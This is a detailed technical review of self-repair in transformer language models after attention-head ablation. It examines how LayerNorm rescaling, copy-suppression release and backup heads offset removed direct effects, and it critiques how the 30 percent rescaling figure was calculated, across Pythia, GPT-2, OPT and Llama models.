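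The selection also affects the rescaling term, which is proportional to both the logit and the change in scale. The correct token probably has a higher logit than usual where a head strongly predicts it, so the same scale ratio adds more. An average over the selected tokens therefore overstates how many logits rescaling adds on ordinary text. The selection also makes the direct effect larger, so rescaling as a percentage of the direct effect could be overstated or understated.

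Two of the results do not depend on the selection. The plot of stream lengths for L11H0 includes tokens regardless of their direct effect, and zero ablation still clearly shortens the stream. Rushing and Nanda also resample-ablated each head of Pythia-1B, a larger parallel-attention model, and averaged the changes over all 1 million tokens. The correct token's logit fell by less than the direct effect for many heads, including some in the last layer, where only the normalization could have compensated. These averages again compare the logit's fall with the original direct effect rather than with the change in direct effect. This weakens the evidence from Pythia-1B, because a head that always favors common words would keep some of its direct effect after resampling and would look repaired for that reason alone.

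Rushing and Nanda say they also chose the heads, picking L11H2 because it "demonstrates this phenomena well" and the head for the logit plot because it "shows our point well". Examples chosen this way can establish that rescaling alone can produce apparent self-repair and that it can outweigh the loss of a helpful head, but not how much rescaling a typical head causes, even among the 12 heads of this layer.

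The size of the effect may also depend on the size of the model. *Neuron-based Multifractal Analysis of Neuron Interaction Dynamics in Large Models* lists Pythia-2.8B with 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads. If each head supplies a smaller part of the stream there, removing one should change the scale less. The result also may not hold for interventions that insert a larger signal of the opposite kind. When Ahmad and colleagues changed two neurons at once, the stream became longer at one to two times the normal dose. When they changed a single neuron in a Llama model, the stream was still in the shrinking range at four times the dose for true statements.

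## Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama on ordinary text: where the 30 percent figure comes from

To find out how common self-repair is, Rushing and Nanda ablated individual attention heads in seven models: Pythia-160M, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B; GPT-2 small, medium and large; and Llama-7B. They used 1 million tokens from The Pile, but fewer for GPT-2 large and Llama-7B.

They resample-ablated each head, calculated self-repair from the actual change in the head's direct effect, and averaged it over the 2 percent of tokens where that head's direct effect was highest. Each head therefore has its own set of tokens, about 20,000 in the larger runs, and two heads' averages can come from quite different kinds of text.

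### Self-repair in seven models

In all seven models, many heads in the later layers show positive self-repair. Heads in the early layers often show breakage instead, which is unsurprising because they mostly supply information to later layers.

When repair occurs, it is usually incomplete, so ablating a repaired head still lowers the correct token's logit a little on average. The amount of repair also varies so much between heads that Rushing and Nanda reject any simple rule, such as that models repair 70 percent of every late head's direct effect.

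Repair varies even more between individual tokens. Rushing and Nanda picked four heads of Pythia-410M and plotted 5,000 tokens for each, with the head's direct effect on one axis and the change in the correct token's logit on the other. Two of the heads, L22H11 and L20H6, look repaired on average, but the repair is negligible on some tokens and exceeds the whole direct effect on others, where the model does better without the head.

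The plots for the other two heads, L23H1 and L20H14, show no clear relation between the direct effect and the change in the logit. Rushing and Nanda find this surprising for L20H14, which has large direct effects on some tokens, and suggest that the model may repair it almost completely. L23H1 is in the last layer of a parallel-attention model, so rescaling must account for much of its scatter, along with any direct effect of the replacement outputs.

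### Splitting the total

Rushing and Nanda next used the remainder method to split each head's self-repair into the response of all later attention heads, the response of all later MLP layers, and a remainder that they attributed to the final normalization.

They plot the remainder for six models. Llama-7B appears in their plot of total self-repair but not in this one, so they give no rescaling measurement for it. They do point out that RMSNorm should produce the same effect.

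In the six models, rescaling matters mostly in the later layers, probably because the outputs of late heads have larger norms and align better with the residual stream. Removing an early head has little direct effect on the final residual stream's norm, so any large change in scale would have to come from changes in later components' outputs.

Heads within one layer also differ greatly, so Rushing and Nanda plot each head as well as the layer's mean. The rescaling axis runs from −1 to 1 logit, which allows for negative values, such as those from ablations that increase the norm of the residual stream.

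### Neurons that stop opposing the head

The MLP part of the split has a different cause. McGrath and colleagues had found that late MLP layers lower the top token's logit less after an ablation, and Rushing and Nanda traced this kind of repair to individual neurons. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds to the head by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. To look for it, they ablated L10H11 in Pythia-160M, took the 2 percent of tokens on which the last MLP layer repaired the most, and found the neuron that repaired the most on each token. That neuron typically had a negative direct effect before the ablation and a less negative one afterwards, even though the layer as a whole usually raised the correct token's logit. Choosing the neuron this way guarantees that it repaired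 something, but not that its direct effect started out negative, so the result supports anti-erasure.

A few neurons can account for much of this self-repair. Rushing and Nanda ablated L30H8 in Llama-7B, whose last MLP layer has 11,008 neurons. On over 40 percent of the selected tokens, the single most helpful neuron for that token made up for 10 percent of the head's direct effect. The helpful neurons change from text to text. For L10H11 in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16 percent of tokens.

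These neurons are only part of the MLP response. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 60 percent of the neurons in the final layer barely change after an ablation, while the other 40 percent each make small changes that largely cancel out. The combined repair from the most helpful neurons can therefore exceed the layer's total repair. Anti-erasure looks less dominant in Llama-7B than in the other three models they examined, because only the top-ranked neuron typically had a negative direct effect before the ablation.

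The final normalization cannot have caused any of these changes, because Rushing and Nanda measured both direct effects at the clean scale. But each MLP layer also normalizes the stream before reading it, and removing an earlier head changes the divisor used there too. Some neurons may therefore respond because this normalization has rescaled their input. The three-way split counts this as an MLP response, and its remainder covers only the final normalization.

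### How the 30 percent was calculated

The plot of rescaling in logits doesn't show how large the effect is relative to what the heads contribute. To express that, Rushing and Nanda divided the rescaling term on each token by the head's clean direct effect on the same token. They replaced any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 100 percent with 100 percent:

$$\text{clipped share} = \min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{\text{rescaling term}}{\mathrm{DE}}\right)\right)$$

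Rushing and Nanda averaged the clipped shares over each head's top 2 percent of tokens, then over the heads in each layer. The 30 percent figure comes from these layer averages, many of which are around 30 percent in most of the six models. They recommend reading the figure as a "directional metric" rather than a precise measurement.

A figure of 30 percent is plausible for a late head. If the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the logit is 10, a scale ratio of 1.016 produces a rescaling term of about 0.15, which is 30 percent of the direct effect. Ratios of that size occurred in Pythia-160M.

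Rushing and Nanda clip the ratio because it is unusable when the direct effect is tiny, as it is for most heads on most tokens. With a rescaling term of 0.15, a direct effect of 0.001 gives a ratio of 15,000 percent, and a direct effect of −0.001 gives −15,000 percent, although the two cases barely differ. Their plot of the unclipped ratio, averaged over all tokens, has an axis that runs from −15,000 to 15,000 percent.

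Unlike this plot, the clipped one also leaves out 98 percent of the tokens, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the clipping and how much from the selection. Selection alone would probably not be enough for every head, because the top 2 percent is chosen separately for each head. A head that rarely affects the logits directly can have tiny direct effects even on its top tokens.

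An invented example shows what clipping does to an average. Suppose five tokens pass the selection for some head:

| Token | Direct effect | Rescaling term | Plain ratio | Clipped share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00 | 0.10 | 5% | 5% |
| B | 1.00 | 0.15 | 15% | 15% |
| C | 0.50 | 0.15 | 30% | 30% |
| D | 0.10 | 0.25 | 250% | 100% |
| E | 0.02 | −0.20 | −1,000% | 0% |
| Average | 0.724 | 0.09 | −140% | 30% |

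The average plain ratio is −140 percent, even though ablating the head caused positive rescaling on four of the five tokens. The negative average comes from token E, where the head does almost nothing. Clipping removes token E's influence and gives a plausible-looking 30 percent. But 20 of those 30 points come from token D, where the head contributes only 0.1 to the logit. On the three tokens where the head matters most, the average is about 17 percent.

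Dividing the average rescaling term by the average direct effect gives about 12 percent. This ratio needs no clipping as long as the average direct effect is well above zero. It weights each token in proportion to the head's contribution there, whereas Rushing and Nanda weighted every selected token equally.

Clipping at 100 percent lowers the average and clipping at zero raises it, so the clipped average could be too high or too low. Clipping at zero is the more serious problem when testing whether rescaling repairs anything at all. If rescaling were pure noise, equal to 50 percent of the direct effect on half the tokens and −50 percent on the other half, it would repair nothing on average, but the clipped average would be 25 percent. The evidence that rescaling favors repair in late layers comes from the unclipped plot in logits and from the last-layer heads of Pythia-160M.

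### A second reading of the same number

Alternatively, Rushing and Nanda suggest that because rescaling so often exceeds the direct effect, the clipped average could partly mean that rescaling is larger in magnitude than the direct effect in 30 percent of cases.

That would be exactly right if every token had a clipped share of either 0 or 100 percent, with no large negative ratios among the zeros. A token whose rescaling term fully offsets the direct effect contributes 100 percent to the average, and no token contributes less than zero, so an average of 30 percent means that at most 30 percent of tokens are fully offset. In the invented example, 20 percent are, because tokens A, B and C supply the rest of the average. Counting by magnitude would give 40 percent, because it would also include token E, where rescaling made the loss larger.

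The two readings of the 30 percent figure have different consequences for ablation measurements. If rescaling offset 30 percent of a head's direct effect on every token, and nothing else responded, ablation would underestimate that effect by 30 percent on every token, and comparisons between tokens would still be sound. If rescaling outweighed the direct effect on 30 percent of the tokens and vanished on the rest, ablation would make a helpful head look harmful on those 30 percent and be accurate on the rest. The wide scatter in the token-level plots suggests that real heads lie somewhere between these two cases, but we can't tell where from an average.

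The second reading fits heads with tiny direct effects best. Almost all of their ratios are far above 100 percent or far below zero, so the clipped average depends mostly on how often the rescaling term is positive and hardly at all on its size. This may be why layers where the rescaling term is small in logits can still have an average near 30 percent.

### Share of the direct effect or share of the self-repair

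The calculation divides by the direct effect, but Rushing and Nanda also describe the result as a share of self-repair. In the introduction, they attribute "possibly 30%" of self-repair to the normalization, and in the discussion they say it explains up to around 30 percent of self-repair on average.

Thirty percent of the direct effect is different from 30 percent of the self-repair. In the earlier example, the head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by 0.2, so self-repair is 0.3. If rescaling accounts for 30 percent of the direct effect, that is 0.15, or half of the self-repair. If it accounts for 30 percent of the self-repair, that is 0.09, or 18 percent of the direct effect. The two shares are equal only when self-repair is complete, and Rushing and Nanda find that it is usually incomplete.

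The share of self-repair due to rescaling is also not a useful measure in some layers. In the last layer of a Pythia model, it is 100 percent for every head, because nothing else can respond to the ablation. In early layers, total self-repair can be negative, and a percentage of it would mean little. The share can also exceed 100 percent if later components increase the loss while rescaling reduces it. Converting one share to the other would require the total self-repair on each token, which can't be recovered after clipping and averaging, so the 30 percent figure is not an estimate of how much self-repair is due to rescaling.

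The abstract of the first preprint included the 30 percent figure, but the published abstract mentions changes in the final LayerNorm scale without giving a percentage. The figure remains in the body of the paper, with both descriptions.

### A side effect of ablating

Rushing and Nanda conclude that an ablation can put a model into an internal state that no input would produce and that training never prepared it for. Its behavior in that state may look purposeful when it isn't. This conclusion does not depend on the exact percentage. Rescaling is their clearest example, because it follows from the arithmetic of normalization and would occur even in a model with no tendency to compensate for anything. They suspect that other apparent cases of self-repair have similarly uninteresting causes.

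They do not claim this about all self-repair, and they cite the 30 percent as a reason for caution. Given how they calculated it, that number is weak support. The neuron measurements are a better reason to think that rescaling explains only part of self-repair, because they record changes in later components at a fixed final scale. Even these changes need not be intentional repair. A neuron that counteracts a head's output will stop doing so when that output disappears, whatever purpose this served.

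For the rest of self-repair, Rushing and Nanda discuss a more speculative explanation, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis. It holds that the residual stream carries a provisional prediction of the next token, and that many components act to reduce its remaining error. When a head is ablated, the signal that triggers its task is still in the stream, and a later head with the same ability can respond to it. Some evidence comes from head L21H1 in GPT-2 medium. Adding its output back into its own input reduced its direct effect, as would be expected if the output signaled that the task was done. Some evidence against the hypothesis is that induction heads, which continue a pattern from earlier in the text, do not seem to be self-repaired, although Rushing and Nanda describe that observation as anecdotal.

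They are not very worried about what imperfect repair means for circuit analysis, the search for the small set of components that carries out a task. Researchers only have to decide whether each component belongs in the set, and a few components usually matter far more than the others, so even a large proportional error in their measured effects rarely changes the decision. Mistakes are more likely with borderline components, especially if some are repaired much more than others. Rescaling is likely to cause trouble there because it can hide the loss of a weak but helpful head or make that loss look like a gain.

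## Retrieval heads in GPT-2 XL, Pythia, OPT and Llama 3.1: an exact account of the repair

Rushing and Nanda had to clip their ratios because most heads have almost no direct effect on most tokens of ordinary text. On a narrow task, the same few heads matter on nearly every prompt, so their average direct effect is large enough to divide by. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, a preprint mainly about why compression does more damage to large language models than to small ones, uses the IOI task in this way. To explain this difference, the researchers split the self-repair after an ablation into three parts, one of which is the rescaling term.

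The researchers ablated what they call retrieval heads, which fetch the right name from earlier in the text. They gave a head half a point on a prompt if, from the final position, it attends most to the correct name and the model predicts that name. The head got another half point if, from the second mention of the repeated name, it attends most to the first mention. Heads that average at least 0.1 qualify, which gives between 27 and 389 heads in each Pythia model. The second criterion lets in heads that only detect the repetition, but the researchers ablated heads in order of their direct effect on the correct name, largest first. They set each head's output to zero at every position in the prompt.

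### Balancing the removed contribution

The score is the logit difference between the correct name and the repeated one, written $m$ here. Five quantities describe each ablation, and all direct effects use the clean scale in both runs:

- $D$, the deficit, is the direct effect that the ablated heads lose. Under zero ablation, this is their entire clean direct effect.
- $H$, the output harm, is the amount by which $m$ falls when the rest of the model runs on.
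- $R$, the copy-suppression release, is the change in the direct effect of a few heads that normally push a predicted name back down.
- $B$, the backup response, is the net change in the direct effect of all other heads and MLP layers.
- $N$, the normalization term, is the part of the change in $m$ that none of these direct effects account for.

They fit together as

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

Total repair is $D - H$, or $R + B + N$, which is self-repair as Rushing and Nanda define it. The downstream response is $R + B$, and $N$ is the rescaling term. In Pythia-2.8B, for example, one ablation removed 0.888 logits. Release ($R$) restored 0.167, the backup response ($B$) 0.180 and normalization ($N$) 0.065, so the logit difference fell by only 0.476.

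The account balances by construction if $N$ is simply the remainder. In GPT-2 XL, however, the researchers report a mismatch of up to 0.004 logits, which they trace to the bias of the final LayerNorm. A remainder can't leave a mismatch, so they presumably also calculated $N$ from the scale itself. With the symbols used here, the rescaling term derived earlier is

$$N = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)(m - D + R + B)$$

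where the second bracket is the logit difference that the ablated model would have at the clean scale. If so, the tiny mismatch is a useful check that the remainder contains rescaling and very little else.

### Copy suppression and its release

The heads behind $R$ include the "negative name movers" that puzzled Wang and colleagues in GPT-2 small. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what one of them, L10H7, does on ordinary text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict another "love". L10H7 responds to this prediction by attending back to the earlier "love" and lowering that word's logit, which raises the probability of "war". When McDougall and colleagues deleted everything the head does except this, it kept 76.9 percent of its effect on the model's predictions.

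On the IOI task, the same mechanism suppresses the right answer. The name movers predict "Mary", so L10H7 attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit. Ablating the name movers leaves the head less of a prediction to suppress, so it subtracts less from the logit, and this reduction is the release. To check that the name movers control this effect, McDougall and colleagues replaced their signal in the negative heads' input with the signal from prompts about other names. The two negative heads then attended about equally to both names.

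Backup heads repair differently. They also copy names, but they attend less to a name that the name movers have already copied. Without the name movers, the backup heads attend to that name more and raise its logit, and this response is part of $B$.

McDougall and colleagues found that the two negative heads accounted for 39 percent of the self-repair after they ablated the name movers. They calculated this share by dividing by the summed changes in the direct effects of later components, with no separate term for the final normalization. The 39 percent is therefore a share of the later components' response, and the heads' share of all self-repair would be lower if rescaling also contributed.

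### GPT-2 XL, from ten heads to 140

In GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, ablating the ten highest-ranked retrieval heads produced 0.97 logits of repair. Release accounted for 0.32 logits and the backup response for 0.51, which leaves about 0.14, or 14 percent of the repair, for the normalization.

The suppressing heads lower the logit difference by only 0.41 in the clean model, so most of their effect was already gone by then. Further repair had to come from elsewhere. With twenty or more heads ablated, the backup response was at least twice the release. At the largest ablations, the removed direct effect exceeded the clean logit difference, yet the average logit difference still favored the correct name.

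The normalization term $N$ never rose above 0.21 logits, and beyond about 140 ablated heads it turned slightly negative, adding to the harm. Ablating more heads lowers the logit difference, so the same change of scale has less to amplify, which could account for the decline after the peak. For $N$ to become negative, however, one of the two factors in its formula must change sign.

LayerNorm can reduce the logit difference if the residual stream becomes longer than it was in the clean run. For example, if the difference would be 1 at the clean scale of 10, a rise in the scale to 10.5 reduces it to 0.952. Deleting heads usually shortens the stream, so the extra length would probably have to come from later components whose outputs grow when much of their usual input is missing.

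$N$ can also be negative if the ablated model prefers the wrong name, because a shorter stream then amplifies that preference. The average logit difference stayed positive, so wrong preferences can't have outweighed correct ones overall. But $N$ is also an average over prompts, and a minority with a wrong preference could pull it slightly below zero. The researchers don't say which of the two occurred.

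### Six Pythia models with similar damage

The damage from ablating ten heads varies by model, from 1.3 to 3.7 logits across the Pythia models. To compare models more fairly, the researchers used 1,000 prompts to choose an ablation for each model that removes about 0.86 logits, then applied it to 2,000 new prompts. If ablating whole heads didn't come within 10 percent of the target, they scaled down the last head's output instead of deleting it. On the new prompts, the deficits ranged from 0.756 to 0.888 logits.

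The table gives the average results in logits. The backup response is the sum of the figures for attention heads and MLP layers, and the last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Pythia model | $D$ | $R$ | $B$ | $N$ | $H$ | Total repair | $N$ as a share of repair | $N$ as a share of $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.161 | 0.120 | −0.067 | 0.864 | 14% | 15% |
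| 1B | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.021 | 0.045 | −0.226 | 1.021 | 4% | 6% |
| 1.4B | 0.756 | 0.003 | 0.752 | 0.028 | −0.027 | 0.783 | 4% | 4% |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.167 | 0.180 | 0.065 | 0.476 | 0.412 | 16% | 7% |
| 6.9B | 0.829 | 0.106 | 0.153 | 0.009 | 0.561 | 0.268 | 3% | 1% |
| 12B | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.144 | 0.049 | 0.581 | 0.270 | 18% | 6% |

Rescaling reduced the harm in every model, but it offset only 1 to 15 percent of the removed direct effect. This share is the figure here most comparable to Rushing and Nanda's 30 percent, because both divide by the direct effect, but it is a ratio of two averages.

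The two shares in the table can move in opposite directions. Between 410M and 12B, the normalization term fell by more than half, from 0.120 to 0.049 logits. $D$ hardly differs between the models, so the term's share of $D$ also fell, from 15 to 6 percent. Its share of the repair rose from 14 to 18 percent because total repair shrank by a larger factor, from 0.864 to 0.270. The share of repair alone could therefore suggest that rescaling matters more in the 12B model, even though its effect there is smaller.

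The small values of $N$ imply small changes in scale. The clean logit differences are between 3.95 and 5.05 on the first set of prompts. Dividing $N$ by the logit difference that each ablated model would have at the clean scale gives scale ratios from about 1.003 at 6.9B to 1.028 at 410M. These ratios are rough because they use averages from two sets of prompts, but they are in the range that Rushing and Nanda measured for single heads in Pythia-160M.

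$N$ does not rise or fall steadily with model size, and six models, each from a single training run, could hardly establish a trend. The preprint's error bars reflect differences between prompts, so they don't show how much $N$ would vary if someone retrained Pythia-6.9B.

The figures might also differ under another design. All the prompts come from 30 templates for one task. Mean or resample ablation of the same heads could give a smaller $N$, and measuring only the correct name's logit could give a larger one, but the researchers didn't try either in these runs.

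### The decline of repair with size

In the three smaller models, repair slightly exceeded the deficit, so the correct name was further ahead after the ablation than before it. Repair fell to 46 percent of the deficit at 2.8B and to 32 percent at 6.9B and 12B. Almost all of this decline was in the downstream response, since $N$ was small throughout.

The researchers propose copy suppression as an explanation. The suppressing heads lower the clean logit difference by about 1.1 logits at 410M but only 0.2 at 12B, so the smaller model has more suppression to release. They suggest that smaller models raise the correct name's logit too far and then rely on suppression to correct this, whereas larger models form the answer more precisely from the start.

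To look for such an overshoot, the researchers applied the final normalization and the unembedding to the stream after each layer. In the four smaller models, the average logit difference rose above its final value and then fell, but in the two largest it was highest at the output. Because this method recomputes the scale at every layer, the logit difference falls if later layers lengthen the stream, even when no layer writes against the correct name, just as a longer stream makes $N$ negative. The researchers therefore don't attribute the whole fall to copy suppression. The overshoot also disappears from the averages when they compare the correct name with all other tokens instead of with the repeated name.

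Copy suppression can't explain the whole decline in repair either. On the 2,000 new prompts, release was near zero at 1B and 1.4B, where repair was complete, and higher in the three largest models, where repair was incomplete. Repair dropped between 1.4B and 2.8B because the net response of the other attention heads fell from 0.754 to 0.093 logits.

The slightly negative release at 1B is odd if the heads were holding the correct name back. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, suggest one possible reason. They found that copy-suppression heads in Pythia help with the IOI task, unlike those in GPT-2 small. Earlier components predict both names strongly, and the heads lower the wrong one, which appears more often. If damage weakens such a head, the correct name loses an advantage, and $R$ is negative. Dahiya and Blondin (2026),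 in *Copying Before Suppression*, also found a head that lowers the repeated name in fully trained Pythia models of 160M, 410M and 1B parameters. But they looked for the head that does this most, whereas the two heads per model in the preprint on compression were chosen mainly by tests on their weights, so the studies may describe different heads.

A simpler possibility is that the suppressing heads had slightly more to suppress than in the clean run. At 1B, the other attention heads more than replaced what the ablation removed, and they may have done so before the suppressing heads read the stream. Either way, the uncertainty affects only how we divide the downstream response between $R$ and $B$, and moving a head from one group to the other does not change $N$.

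Repair also declines with model size when ten heads are ablated in each model, from about 80 percent of the deficit at 410M to 29 percent at 12B. It declines again when the retrieval heads' weights are reduced to 4-bit precision, a common way to compress a model. The share of the deficit that reaches the output then rises from 0.55 at 410M to 0.91 at 12B, though not at every step. The heads still produce output in this experiment, so repair doesn't depend on deleting them. In Pythia-410M, a deliberately crude version of the same compression reduced the direct effect of ten heads by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54. The researchers didn't report how much of this repair was due to rescaling.

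These results do not show that large models in general repair little. McGrath and colleagues found the 70 percent figure in a model about the same size as Pythia-6.9B, for which the comparable figure, without rescaling, is 31 percent. They ablated whole attention layers during factual recall, so the task and the choice of components may matter as much as model size.

### OPT and Llama 3.1

The researchers repeated the analysis on OPT, a family of open models from Meta. They plotted the same breakdown for OPT-125M and OPT-6.7B, the smallest and largest of the four models they tested, while ablating more and more retrieval heads. In both models, a substantial gap remained between the actual logit difference and the one expected without repair, and normalization accounted for part of it. The preprint gives no figures for its size.

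At a deficit of 0.5 logits, release again offset less in the larger of the four OPT models. In OPT-6.7B, it was slightly negative and added to the harm. Total repair may also shrink with size. With 4-bit weights in the retrieval heads, 41 percent of the deficit reached the output in OPT-125M and 98 percent in OPT-6.7B. Even where total repair was near zero, the rescaling term $N$ may not have been, because a positive $N$ could have canceled a harmful response from later components.

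The preprint plots a single series of ablations for Llama 3.1 8B, in which all three terms again make up the gap. Llama is the only model in the preprint that uses RMSNorm, so a value for $N$ would have helped test whether the type of normalization matters, but the preprint doesn't give one. The plot also can't show where Llama falls in the comparison by size, because the damage in this series isn't matched to the damage in the other models.

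### Preventing later heads from responding

All the figures for $R$ and $B$ depend on reading direct effects at a fixed scale, but the researchers also tested the downstream response without relying on that method. They ablated the retrieval heads as before, but held other heads at their clean outputs at the final position so that these heads couldn't react. If those reactions had been protecting the answer, preventing them should make the ablation more harmful.

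For each model, they chose the smallest set of backup heads that covered 90 percent of the positive attention response on the first set of prompts. They held this set fixed in one run, and held both this set and the suppressing heads fixed in another. All values except the number of heads are in logits.

| Pythia model | Backup heads held | Net attention response | Extra harm with backup heads held | Harm with both groups held | Deficit with both groups held |
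|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 9 | 0.171 | 0.145 | 0.728 | 0.797 |
| 1B | 1 | 1.106 | 0.101 | 0.815 | 0.795 |
| 1.4B | 14 | 0.754 | 0.381 | 0.464 | 0.707 |
| 2.8B | 19 | 0.093 | 0.840 | 1.770 | 0.888 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 0.068 | 0.114 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| 12B | 34 | 0.071 | 0.297 | 1.018 | 0.851 |

Harm increased in every model. At 1.4B, the deficit fell by 0.049 logits because the researchers had only scaled down the last ablated head, which could still react to the heads they held. With both groups held, harm was higher than in the ordinary ablation, and the smallest difference was 0.344 logits, at 6.9B. In four of the six models, harm exceeded the deficit, so no repair remained.

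Holding heads fixed also affects the length of the residual stream, so some of the extra harm could come from a change in rescaling, which the researchers don't report for these runs. That part is unlikely to be large. In the 6.9B model, for example, the whole normalization term in the ordinary ablation was 0.009 logits.

The larger models also respond more than their net figures show. In the 12B model, the attention heads together restored only 0.071 logits, but preventing 34 of them from responding caused a loss of 0.297 logits. The researchers raise the possibility that some heads may respond helpfully while others counteract them, so that most of the response cancels in the sum, but they haven't tested this.

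At 1B, a single backup head accounts for nearly all of the positive response. Holding it fixed added only 0.101 logits of harm, even though the net attention response was 1.106. Holding the suppressing heads fixed as well added another 0.940. The suppressing heads therefore seem to have compensated when the backup head was held fixed, which supports the simpler explanation for their negative release. It also means that a small $R$ in the ordinary ablation doesn't show that a model has little suppression to release.

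In another experiment, the researchers removed the retrieval heads' output only from the input of selected later heads and left it in the residual stream for everything else. The suppressing heads subtracted less, as expected if they react directly to the retrieved name. The backup heads barely changed or became slightly less helpful, so their response to the full ablation must depend on other changes in the model. The result also makes it less likely that the backup heads respond merely because the normalization before them divides by a smaller number, since that number would have changed in this experiment too if the researchers removed the output before the normalization.

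## Freezing every LayerNorm in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small has 25 LayerNorms. Each of its 12 layers has one before the attention heads and another before the MLP layer, and a final one follows the last layer. A head in layer 9 (counting from zero) has six LayerNorms after it. Only the last acts directly on the logits, while the other five rescale the inputs to later heads and MLP layers.

Freezing the final scale leaves those five free to change, and the rescaling shares given so far don't include their effects. *Conditional Co-Ablation* freezes all 25 LayerNorms in GPT-2 small to test whether changed scales make the backup heads look important.

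### How rescaling changes what later components do

If an ablation removes $C$ from the stream and leaves $R$, the next component loses the input from $C$ and also receives $R/S'$ instead of $R/S$. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* calls this a zero-sum dynamic, because a component that writes a longer vector shrinks every other component's contribution to the normalized stream.

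An attention head scores each position it can attend to by comparing a query vector from the current position with a key vector from that position. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights. If the stream at the current position gets shorter, the query gets longer, and all the scores grow by about the same factor. The token with the highest score then gets even more of the attention. For example, if "Mary" scores 3 points higher than the only other candidate, it gets 95.3 percent of the attention. A scale ratio of 1.05 increases the lead to 3.15 and the attention to 95.9 percent.

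A neuron in an MLP layer can react more abruptly. Suppose its weighted input is 2 and its bias is −2, so its output is zero. The same scale ratio raises the weighted input to 2.1 but leaves the bias alone, so the neuron's output becomes slightly positive and its direct effect changes, even though nothing new has entered the stream.

### Removing the name movers

Zero-ablating the three name mover heads that Wang and colleagues had identified lowered the average logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29 on four sets of 96 IOI prompts. The three heads had contributed 2.52 logits, so self-repair made up for about 2.24.

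Most of it came from other attention heads. The eight backup name movers together raised the logit difference by 0.57 before the ablation and by 1.68 after it. The remaining 133 heads, which include the negative name movers, went from lowering the logit difference by 0.77 to raising it by 0.39.

These contributions use each run's own final scale, so the increase to 1.68 includes some rescaling. Rescaling can't explain most of the increase, because the scale would have to fall by about two thirds to triple a contribution, and no change of scale could turn −0.77 into +0.39. If the ablation had shortened the final stream by 10 percent, the backups would still have contributed 1.51 at the clean scale, and the final rescaling term would have been 0.23 logits, about a tenth of the self-repair. The researchers don't report the actual change in the scale.

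They also held the eight backups at their clean outputs after removing the name movers, which lowered the logit difference by another 0.57. So the backups' response accounts for part of the repair. But this doesn't show why the backups respond, and rescaled inputs could be one reason.

### Scoring heads by how much more they matter

The backups are hard to find by ablating heads in the intact model, where ablating all eight causes a drop of only 0.30 logits. Ablating the three name movers causes a drop of 0.28, and ablating all eleven heads together causes a drop of 1.30.

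The researchers' method, conditional co-ablation, uses this dependence. It ablates each of the 141 other heads twice, first in the intact model and then in a model with the name movers already ablated. Each head's score is the increase in its ablation effect from the first case to the second.

The effect here covers the whole vocabulary. If ablating a head changes the logit of token $i$ by $v_i$, and the intact model gives that token probability $p_i$, the size of the effect is

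$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \sum_i p_i\,(v_i-\bar v)^2, \qquad \bar v = \sum_i p_i v_i$$

averaged over prompts. This is the variance of the logit changes, with likely tokens counting for more. Subtracting $\bar v$ removes any constant shift. The score for head $u$ is then

$$\text{growth}_u = \mathcal{E}(\text{effect of } u \text{ without the name movers}) - \mathcal{E}(\text{effect of } u \text{ in the intact model})$$

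Suppose the intact model gives the token "Mary" a probability of 0.5, and ablating a head lowers only its logit, by 0.2. The effect size is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2², or 0.01. If the same ablation lowers the logit by 0.4 after the name movers are removed, the effect size is 0.04, an increase of 0.03.

The researchers tested the ranking with ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head scores higher than a randomly chosen head of another kind. A random ranking gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Growth scored 0.941, compared with 0.603 for the effect in the intact model and 0.758 for the effect after the name movers are removed.

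The ranking had an AUC of 0.941, but only four of its top eight heads, and six of its top 20, were documented backups. AUC compares each backup with each non-backup head, and most of the 1,064 pairs (eight backups times 133 other heads) are easy to rank correctly.

Wang and colleagues labeled heads as backups by their direct effects after ablating the name movers, which had already changed the LayerNorm scales. The researchers therefore built a second reference set using only the intact model, selecting heads that attend to the correct name and can copy it but contribute little. Five heads qualified, three of them documented backups. Ranking heads by growth identified these five with an AUC of 0.983 with no LayerNorm frozen.

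### What freezing did to the ranking

Rescaling could still account for part of the growth. Removing the name movers probably reduces the norm of the residual stream, so each remaining head's output makes up a larger share of the stream, and ablating any of these heads might have a larger effect.

In one control, the researchers took 5,000 random sets of three heads and chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage to the task, size of the change in the output, and depth. When they removed these sets instead, the AUC for finding the backups averaged about 0.40. But they didn't match the sets on how much they changed the scale, so this control can't rule out rescaling.

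A direct test repeated the ablated runs using LayerNorm values recorded on the intact run. A scale freeze fixed only the denominator of every LayerNorm, while a full freeze fixed both the denominator and the mean.

| LayerNorm in the ablated runs | AUC for the backups | Average growth, backups | Average growth, other heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.941 | 0.076 | −0.001 |
| Scale freeze | 0.983 | 0.062 | −0.030 |
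| Full freeze | 0.978 | not reported | not reported |

Freezing the scales made the backups easier to find, reducing the number of wrongly ordered pairs from about 63 to about 18. The backups kept 81 percent of their growth, losing 0.014 on average, while the other heads lost 0.029. Rescaling had mostly added growth to heads that were not backups, so it was not what made the backups stand out.

The researchers don't explain why the other heads' average becomes negative. A negative score means that a head matters less once the name movers are gone. That would make sense for heads that direct the name movers to the correct name. With ordinary LayerNorms, rescaling may have hidden this loss by making other effects larger.

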